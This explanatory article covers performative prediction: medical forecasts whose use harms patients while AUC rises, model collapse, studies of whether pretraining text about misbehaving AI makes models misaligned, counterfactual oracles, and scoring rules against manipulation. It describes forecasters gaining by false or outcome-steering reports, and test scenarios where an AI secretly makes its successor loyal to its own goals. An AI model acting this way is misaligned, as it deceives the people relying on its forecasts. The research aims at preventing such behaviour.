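| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing | 70% | 70% |
| Survival, fast-growing | 50% | 30% |
| Survival overall | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

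AUC, the hospital's main accuracy measure, is a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half. AUC rises because the new policy widens the gap between the two types of patient, even though one patient in ten has died who would otherwise have lived.

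A model can also become less accurate because it helped patients. Suppose a model identifies half of a group of patients as having a 30% risk of a heart attack and the rest as having a 10% risk. If doctors treat the high-risk half and reduce their risk to 15%, the share of all patients who have heart attacks falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this drop would lose a tool that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

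Interpreting a change in AUC requires knowing whom the hospital treated before. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse, a rise in AUC is a sign of harm if the hospital used to treat everyone and now treats only patients with good forecasts. If it used to treat nobody, the same rise is a sign of benefit. This rule requires a single yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy that ignored it.

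They also calculated the effects for many combinations of group size, treatment effect and baseline risk. Harmful policies with steady or rising AUC appeared even when the treatment worked about equally well for both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The problem can therefore occur without extreme conditions, though these calculations don't measure how many hospitals have it.

Doctors do use forecasts in this way. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with poor prospects. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a more direct case, in which doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a patient's predicted risk of death is high, and the patient dies. It contrasts this with hospital readmission models, where a high-risk forecast can prompt follow-up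 care that prevents the readmission.

A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example. The model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, the new policy can't have changed either group's outcomes. They therefore call such a model useless for treatment decisions.

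Retraining removes this warning sign. On the new records, the model learns to predict 30%, which is correct as long as the hospital keeps withholding treatment. The hospital still treats only the patients with better forecasts, so further retraining changes nothing. The model's expected squared error is now 0.21, compared with 0.23 when everyone received treatment.

The averaging update would therefore settle on the harmful policy, and minimising loss in use would also favour that policy over treating everyone. The medical study can't help decide between these views because it covers a single deployment without retraining. It does show that accuracy after deployment is a poor substitute for data on patient survival.

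### Models trained on their own output

A generative model can influence the training data of later models without anyone acting on a prediction, because people publish the text or images it produces and developers collect them to train the next model. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported that repeating this process makes models lose the rarer parts of the original data, an effect known as model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that collapse doesn't occur if developers keep the original data and add the generated data to it.

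A bell curve is enough to show why both can be right. Suppose a developer draws n samples from the true distribution, fits a bell curve to them, draws n new samples from the fitted curve, fits another, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the mean of the curve they came from, so on average

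new variance = (n − 1)/n × old variance.

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because the average is raised by a few runs in which the variance happened to grow. The centre of the curve also moves, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

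Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, as statisticians often do, removes the bias in the variance estimate and keeps the expected variance constant. The median variance still falls to about 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds, because each model inherits the previous model's sampling errors and nothing in the procedure corrects them.

Rare items are especially likely to be lost. A type of sentence that makes up 1% of the data has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample of 100 sentences. If the fitted model then gives it a probability of zero, no later model can recover it.

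The same process can occur in a yes-or-no forecast, which links it to the bank and coin examples. If a model's prediction makes an event occur with exactly the predicted probability p, every forecast is a fixed point. Retraining then doesn't pull p toward any particular value, and p moves only by chance until it reaches 0 or 1.

The model's expected squared error on its own data, p(1 − p), also shrinks on average to (n − 1)/n of its previous value each round. Each update just sets p to the proportion observed in the latest sample, but an observer who saw only the falling loss might conclude that the system was learning to make its data easier to predict.

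**Keeping the original data.** Now suppose the developer keeps the original 100 samples and every later batch, and fits each new curve to all of them. Round k then multiplies the expected variance by

1 − 1/(nk²).

Each new batch is a smaller part of the total, so the reductions shrink quickly. With n = 100, the expected variance is still 98.4% of the original after 100 rounds, and further rounds don't lower that rounded figure. This supports Gerstgrasser and colleagues' reply, at least for the bell curve.

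By the hundredth round, the training set is 100 times as large, which may cost too much. The developer can instead draw just 100 samples per round from the growing pool. If every generation adds the same amount to the pool, the expected variance again stays at about 98.4%.

The result changes if each generation produces as much data as all the earlier ones combined. The original data stay in the pool but soon make up a negligible share of it. Drawing 100 samples per round then leaves about 77% of the original variance after 100 rounds, and the decline never stops. Keeping the original data therefore does not prevent the decline if the synthetic data grow fast enough and the developer samples from the pool without regard to origin. If the developer instead includes 10 fresh real samples in every 100, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original.

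The disagreement about model collapse is therefore largely about how people will produce and select training data. Web archives keep old pages, which makes collapse less likely, while a rapid increase in machine-written text makes it more likely. People also choose which outputs to publish, and developers filter what they collect. The bell-curve calculation leaves out both kinds of selection, which could preserve variety or reduce it further.

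### Text about AI as a self-fulfilling forecast

A language model learns to predict text, and some of that text contains predictions about how AI systems will behave. When a developer tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it does what it predicts an AI assistant would do next. If most of the training text describes AI systems that deceive people and resist shutdown, the model might do the same.

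Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, drew attention to this possibility in the March 2025 post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. "Misalignment" here means pursuing aims that a system's developers didn't intend. In Transformer's article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner still calls the idea "pretty hypothetical".

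Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested it by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The researchers compared four versions:

- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary web text and other standard data.
- For the filtered model, they removed most text about AI, which was about 9% of the main dataset, and replaced it with other text.
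- For the third model, they added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly, equal to about 1% of the data.
- For the fourth, they added the same amount of text about AI systems that face similar temptations and behave well.

They then presented each model with thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. One set of questions was based on articles and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered its scenarios. A second set was based on a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

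| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence is much stronger for good examples than for bad ones. Documents about good behaviour greatly reduced misaligned choices, even on questions they didn't cover. Documents about bad behaviour increased misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the questions they covered and had no effect on the others. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so both rates are close to no preference.

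The comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models is the best evidence that existing text about AI does harm, because it involves no synthetic documents. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the comparison can't show whether the negative stories caused the difference. The filtered model also had little exposure to these dilemmas and, as Tice and colleagues acknowledge, probably didn't know why a misaligned action would be tempting.

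All four models went through the same further training to make them helpful and safe. With a system prompt that asked for good behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose misaligned actions 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on documents about undesirable behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress later. But when they added such documents only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm remained after the further training.

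Each full training run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so the researchers didn't repeat runs with different random starting points. Their error bars reflect differences in how they worded and ordered the questions, not variation between training runs. The lack of repeat runs is a reason for caution about the six-point increase, but it is much less of a problem for the fall from 45% to 9%.

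AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that any one writer's contribution is "a drop in the ocean", since models already learn from thousands of stories about good and bad AI. The experiments are consistent with that. A 5,000-token story would be one part in 100 million of a 500-billion-token dataset, whereas the synthetic documents in the experiments made up about 1%. Even if the total volume of text about AI matters, a single author who stops writing about the risks would make almost no difference. The post also argues that if the effect is real, AI companies should clean their data and nobody needs to stop discussing alignment.

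A more serious objection is that choosing between two written options may reveal little about how a system behaves when it has a task to complete. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported relevant experiments. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini after its initial training. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and the third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

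On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests where a model carries out tasks, such as coding problems it can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

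The conversation results fit poorly with the self-fulfilling hypothesis, which predicts that bad examples make behaviour worse. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may help by drawing the model's attention to alignment. If so, the documents' subject mattered more than the behaviour they described.

The two studies don't contradict each other outright. OpenAI added about 340 million tokens of synthetic text after the initial training, while Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion for each model in their main experiment. But Tice and colleagues also got strong results with only 500 million tokens added late, so the amount of text is unlikely to explain the whole difference in results. OpenAI's longer reasoning training and more realistic tests are more plausible explanations. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that training on documents can work better than training on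 example conversations, which suggests the approach isn't limited to one set of stories.

These experiments fit the view that training moves a model's predictions toward the observed text and that its predictions for similar cases change together. The documents were fixed in advance, so the models couldn't influence them. The self-fulfilling prediction is the one the writers made about AI, and the model makes it come true by imitating the behavior they described.

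The experiments also cover only half of a feedback loop, testing how text affects a model's behaviour but not how that behaviour affects the text later models learn from. *Alignment midtraining for animals* notes that this may already be happening, since people write about their conversations with chatbots and the default assistant character increasingly reflects such text. Testing the whole loop would require training several generations of models, each on what people wrote about the previous one.

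### Telling a prediction's effect from ordinary drift

*When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes external drift in real-world data, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients, from drift that a model causes, as when a triage system changes which patients arrive and when. Retraining handles both the same way, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which one occurred.

Comparing results before and after deployment is a weak test for the same reason. In the radiotherapy example, the new policy reduced overall survival from 60% to 50%. If an unrelated problem lowered survival by another three points in the same year, a before-and-after comparison would show a 13-point fall and overstate the harm the model caused. An unrelated improvement could hide that harm.

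Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns doctors or other care-givers to work with or without the model. The unrelated problem then affects both groups. Survival is 57% in one and 47% in the other, and the ten-point difference is the model's effect. Such a trial directly measures what matters to patients. It can measure the effect of several rounds of retraining only if it continues that long and the two groups' data stay separate.

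*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for systems that handle a continuous stream of cases. The test, CheckerBoard, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. For example, a payment company could label all small transactions as fraud and all large ones as genuine for 1,000 cases, reverse the labels for the next 1,000, and keep alternating.

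In each period, the software measures how the mix of cases changed between the first 100 and the last 100. It then compares the changes for cases whose imposed labels were correct with those for cases whose labels were wrong. If fraudsters change their behaviour when the system catches them, the changes should follow the labels each time the labels switch. A seasonal rise in small payments would continue whichever label they had, so it shouldn't show up in the test as an effect of the predictions.

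In simulations of 100,000 cases, the method detected feedback more often when each labelling period was longer, because the effect had more time to build up. When periods were short, it often missed very weak feedback. When there was no feedback, it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs in some settings, although the researchers had set the statistical test's threshold at 1%. They consider this rate promising compared with other drift detectors, but a company would want to repeat the test before redesigning a system because of one alarm.

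The simulated feedback also responded to labels in a simple way, and the three more realistic datasets had artificial feedback added. Gower-Winter and colleagues say they know of no dataset in which anyone has detected this kind of drift, so they couldn't check the method against a known real case.

The main drawback is that the system has to make some predictions that no evidence supports. The company can limit this by leaving most cases to its usual model, but the simulations show that this makes detection less likely. A payment company might accept a few hundred wrong labels, but a hospital could hardly assign forecasts of death by an arbitrary pattern. It could instead randomly choose which doctors see the model's real forecasts.

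## Rules of training and publication that limit the effect

A forecaster can't gain by influencing an outcome if it is scored only on cases it didn't influence. A developer can arrange this by hiding some forecasts and training only on those. Other rules keep every forecast public but change how forecasts are scored, or divide the influence among many forecasters. These rules are usually meant to produce a correct forecast, so when several forecasts would each come true, as in the bank example, they don't determine which one is published.

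### Scoring only the hidden forecasts

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle. For each question, a random draw decides whether people will see the answer. Usually they will, and then the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads it. Occasionally, in what they call an erasure, the software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. The reward is

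I × S(answer, outcome),

where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. Since only unread answers earn anything, the system does best by reporting how likely the event is when nobody reads the forecast.

Suppose a newspaper's system forecasts many elections like the disruptive one, and the software hides 1% of the forecasts at random and trains the system only on those elections. The favourite wins 90% of them, so the system learns to forecast 90%. When the newspaper prints that forecast in the other 99% of elections, enough supporters stay at home to cut the favourite's chance to 64%, which makes the published forecast 26 points too high. A published forecast of 77.7% would be correct, but the system doesn't learn to give it because it would score worse than 90% in the hidden cases. Learning is also slow, because 10,000 elections yield only 100 outcomes to train on.

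Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Whenever investors saw a forecast, the profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because publication raised profits by 30%. For that company, a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct, and training on published outcomes would have moved the network's forecast to that value.

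The rule limits the effect in a system that minimises its loss, because no forecast can change the outcome it is scored on. It also keeps a system that updates toward observed outcomes from updating toward the effects of its own announcements. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) adds that a plain sequence predictor can use the design without any reward function. The rule protects less well if the system maximises its total reward over time, since a forecast that people read in spring can make the hidden questions in autumn easier. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require separate episodes, so that the system gains nothing from making later questions easier.

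Other forecasts can also influence outcomes in the hidden cases. If the newspaper hides an answer and then puts the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle's best answer takes into account what people will do after reading the second oracle's answer. Two newspapers that each hide 1% of their forecasts independently have the same problem, because readers still see one newspaper's forecast in 99% of the cases that the other hides. Each system therefore learns from outcomes that the other has influenced. To prevent this, the newspapers would need to share a random draw and hide both forecasts at once.

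Answers to some questions can't be scored while they stay hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an unread answer about whether a treatment works is useless for training unless somebody then tries the treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a medical method similar to the erasure, in which a hold-out set of patients receives standard care whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes give clean data for retraining, but some of them may miss a treatment that the model would have recommended.

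In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the system's planning model. The system answers as if nobody would read its forecast, although people always do. This means that everyone gets a forecast, but errors in the planning model are harder to find because nobody observes a real case in which the forecast was hidden. The paper also notes that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions. If a regulator reads that a bank has a 65% chance of failing if nobody reacts, the forecast is useful because the regulator can act to prevent the failure.

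Training on hidden cases doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore its influence in other cases. The selective forecaster described earlier, for example, could match an honest one on every hidden case. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles are safer only to the extent that they come to ignore the consequences of their predictions. How far they do so depends on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it internally, and how oracles interact.

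Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits what the system can say. It picks from a list of answers that its developers consider safe, and people always read the answer. This prevents long manipulative messages but not self-fulfilling forecasts. If the list contained only 10% and 90%, the bank forecaster could still cause runs. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions to ask such an oracle are ones like this, where giving an answer makes an unlikely possibility likely.

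### Forecasters that compete

A forecaster that gives a separate forecast for each possible action still has an incentive to report falsely, as the Covid example showed. Suppose a doctor asks for the chance of survival under two treatments, where the true chances are 50% and 25%, and picks the one with the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports the true chances, the doctor picks the better treatment and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the better treatment, the doctor picks the other one, and the expected error falls to 0.1875 because the result is easier to predict. The false forecast is never scored, because nobody sees what the better treatment would have done.

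Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, removes this incentive by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If two forecasters report p₁ and p₂ for the chosen treatment and the true probability is q, the expected loss of the one that reported p₁ is

[(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)².

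The uncertainty terms cancel, so neither forecaster gains from a more predictable outcome.

The doctor also needs a rule for combining the reports, such as believing the higher one for each treatment. If both forecasters report 20% for the better treatment, they tie at zero. Either can then beat its rival by 0.09 by switching to 50%, which makes the doctor choose that treatment. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this rule, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and the forecasts for that action are honest.

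Forecasts for rejected actions earn no score, so the forecasters gain nothing by lying about them but have little reason to be accurate. Choosing at random among a few acceptable actions gives them a reason to be accurate, and the decision maker never risks having to take a terrible action. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can produce this result, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

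The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the list of actions is detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for forecasts about restaurants without saying which dish they would order. A forecast of a disappointing lunch could then lead the professor to order something cheap, and so come true. A longer, more detailed list prevents this, and repeatedly halving the list finds the best of 1,024 actions in ten comparisons.

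No practical list would cover a bank run, because thousands of depositors each react to the forecast in their own way. When competing forecasters contribute to a single public number, one of them can even gain by shifting the outcome. Suppose the newspaper prints the average of two forecasts, and both forecasters announce a 90% chance of a run, which is correct. If one of them switches to 10%, the newspaper prints 50% and the chance of a run falls to 47.6%. The forecaster that switched is now off by 37.6 points and the other by 42.4, so the one that switched scores better.

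Hudson tested joint scoring in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes, where a randomly generated network set the true probabilities. Training used the full gradient of the loss, including each forecast's effect on the choice of action, an effect that ordinary training leaves out. Without competition, the model became more accurate about the actions the decision maker chose. Its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker stopped benefiting from further training. With competition, both kinds of accuracy improved and the decision maker kept benefiting.

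Competition also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. A model that competed against an identical copy of itself behaved like one trained with a stop-gradient. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model worked faster and better. These results show that joint scoring can cancel an incentive the experimenter built in, but not how it performs with real data. Hudson names testing with real data as the next step.

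Joint scoring mainly helps with loss minimisers, because a system that only follows observed outcomes never had the incentive that joint scoring cancels. If scores add up over time, an easier question next month helps all the forecasters equally, so that benefit also cancels unless one forecaster can make later questions harder only for its rivals.

### Removing uncertainty from the score

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* offers a rule that needs only one forecaster and no list of actions. It estimates how much of the loss comes from the event's uncertainty and subtracts that part. Suppose the newspaper publishes the same forecast p for n similar banks, and a share s of them suffer runs. The loss is then

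(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

This rule's expected loss is (f(p) − p)², the squared error of the announced probability. For the bank, announcing 10%, 60% or 90% gives the lowest expected loss, zero, whereas announcing 100% minimised the loss under ordinary squared error. Unlike the exponential scoring rules described earlier, this rule doesn't need a limit on how strongly people respond.

It needs at least two independent outcomes for every forecast, a requirement that is hard to meet with bank runs because they spread from one bank to another. The loss is also noisy. With ten banks per forecast, chance typically moves the loss of a correct 10% forecast by about 0.013, while announcing 100% raises the expected loss by only 0.003. A developer would need many rounds to tell the two forecasts apart.

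### Markets of small traders

A market can weaken the incentive without any special scoring rule. In the model that Treutlein and Hudson analyse, each trader submits a forecast, and the market's forecast is the average weighted by each trader's share of the capital. The public responds only to that average. Under squared error, the best forecast p for a trader with a share w satisfies

p − f = w × f′ × (p − 1/2),

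where f and f′ are the true probability and its slope at the market's forecast. This is the earlier equation for a single loss minimiser with the slope multiplied by w. A trader who can barely move the market therefore does best by predicting what will happen.

For the first biased coin, a single loss minimiser would announce 83.3%, while two equal traders would each announce 78.6%. Ten traders would each announce 75.6%, and a hundred would each announce 75.1%, close to the correct 75%.

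One large trader can prevent this. If one trader holds half the capital and many small traders hold the rest, the large trader announces a 78.2% chance of heads and the small traders announce 75.4%. The market's forecast is 76.8%, but heads comes up 75.4% of the time, so the small traders are more accurate than the market. Treutlein and Hudson note that readers might then prefer to follow the small traders, but if everybody did, the model would no longer describe who influences the outcome.

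In the model, each trader forecasts once and knows how the public will respond. With repeated trading, the incentive to surprise competitors can return. In the bank example, the traders could settle near 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on what they expect one another to announce.

### Training on the whole past

Armstrong's backwards-facing oracle trains on its average past loss, so its best forecast under squared error is the frequency so far. A system that always announces this frequency updates by averaging, and its steps shrink as the record grows. After 1,000 outcomes, one more outcome moves the forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point. As with other averaging updates, the forecast can settle only at a fixed point.

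In the bank example, the backward-looking forecast can take a very long time to settle. Suppose the newspaper starts with records of 100 banks, 65 of which had runs. Retraining on the latest outcomes alone would raise the forecast to 90%. The backward-looking forecast also rises but, leaving chance aside, reaches only 72% after 10,000 banks and doesn't pass 85% until after six million. Throughout, it stays within about two percentage points of the actual rate of runs, because in this example every forecast between 60% and 90% nearly comes true.

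A forecast that averages all past outcomes adjusts slowly when behaviour changes for reasons other than the forecast itself. If runs have occurred at 10% of the first 10,000 banks and then become twice as common regardless of what the newspaper prints, the forecast will be only 15% after another 10,000 banks, although the true rate is now 20%. Averaging also does not restrain an outer loop that compares whole systems by their results in live use.

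### Choosing among correct forecasts

The newspaper can print 10%, 60% or 90% and be right each time, so accuracy gives it no reason to prefer one.

**Random choice.** Treutlein and Hudson's case for an oracle that doesn't optimise its choice is strongest if randomly chosen fixed points are likely to be safe. Random choice prevents a hidden goal in the system from determining the forecast, and nobody can profit by knowing the result in advance. The bank example fails the safety condition, because the average chance of a run is 53% if each correct forecast is equally likely to be chosen. To choose randomly among correct forecasts, the newspaper must know which ones would come true. It then also knows how many runs each would cause, and ignoring that information is hard to defend.

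**Choice by starting point.** When a system follows observed outcomes, its starting forecast determines the choice by default. This requires no list of correct forecasts and no agreement about values. If the starting forecast comes from hidden cases or old records, there is also some reason to think it reflects what people would have done anyway.

But small differences in those records can determine whether the result is 10% or 90%, and whoever sets the first forecast can steer the result without appearing to choose it. Old records can also perpetuate past injustices. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a mortality model trained on records from a time when some groups received less aggressive care. The model may learn that treating these groups is futile, and doctors who believe it then treat them less.

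**Choice by stated values.** The newspaper could announce that, among correct forecasts, it prefers the one that leads to the fewest runs, and print 10%. Readers would then know the reason for the choice and could object to it. Correctness has to come first, because a system rewarded only for preventing runs would announce about 1%, which lowers the chance of a run to 8.1% but is false. Readers who learned of this might stop believing the newspaper, and its forecasts would then no longer have the same effect.

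For a single decision maker, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes scoring the forecaster by how well the outcome matches the decision maker's stated values, plus an accuracy bonus too small to change the decision. In the doctor's case, the forecaster could score 1 if the patient survives, plus 0.2 times one minus the squared error. Honest forecasts then score 0.65 on average, while the lie that leads to the worse treatment scores 0.41.

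Hudson objects that decision makers often can't specify their values well enough for this method. A doctor who cares only about survival can do so, but a government that has to weigh infections against school closures would find it much harder. The method can also fail if the outcome changes what decision makers want or their ability to report it honestly.

### Steering on purpose

Perdomo argues that a good forecaster has to use its influence, because forecasts that pass the checks described earlier can still be of little use. Forecasts pass if an observer couldn't tell real outcomes from ones drawn at random using the forecast probabilities. In his example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster that alternates at random between 50% and very slightly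 more passes every test that doesn't react to tiny changes in the forecast. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, nearly the worst possible. Announcing either 0 or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01.

The example shows that such checks don't reward usefulness, but it doesn't show that a lower loss makes a prediction more useful. Announcing 0% makes the event happen 1% of the time and announcing 100% makes it happen 99% of the time, yet both have the same loss. If the event is a bank run, the difference matters a great deal to depositors, but squared error doesn't account for it. Perdomo recognises this and says part of the answer is to rethink the goals of prediction and how the loss function reflects them. For instance, a developer could choose a loss that directly rewards one outcome.

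Interest in steering has spread beyond forecasting theory. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026), on computer models that track real systems such as road traffic, takes up Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's point that a model can predict well by fitting present conditions or by changing them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a sampling method that uses a model's influence to improve the representation of marginalised groups in later data. Users must define fairness before applying the method, which may reduce accuracy and amplify labelling errors over time.

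The same review describes two views of how forecasters should handle their influence on outcomes, both of which the philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds unsatisfactory. The appraisal view holds that influence can be good and that forecasters may use it. Khosrowi objects that values may then shape a model in ways that damage its credibility. The mitigation view holds that forecasters should model people's responses and adjust the forecast to counteract the effect, but he objects that this may give up real benefits. Printing the correct forecast with the fewest runs partly avoids both problems, but only where a harmless correct forecast exists.

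*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for an equilibrium and calls for "continuous institutional engagement" with deployed systems. It cites a study by the sociologists MacKenzie and Millo, who found that a formula for option prices "made itself true" because traders used it. Continuing oversight makes sense because depositors who have seen several published forecasts may respond differently to the next one, which would move the fixed points. But an institution that reviews the bank forecasts every year still has to decide whether to publish 10% or 90%, which requires estimating how depositors will respond.
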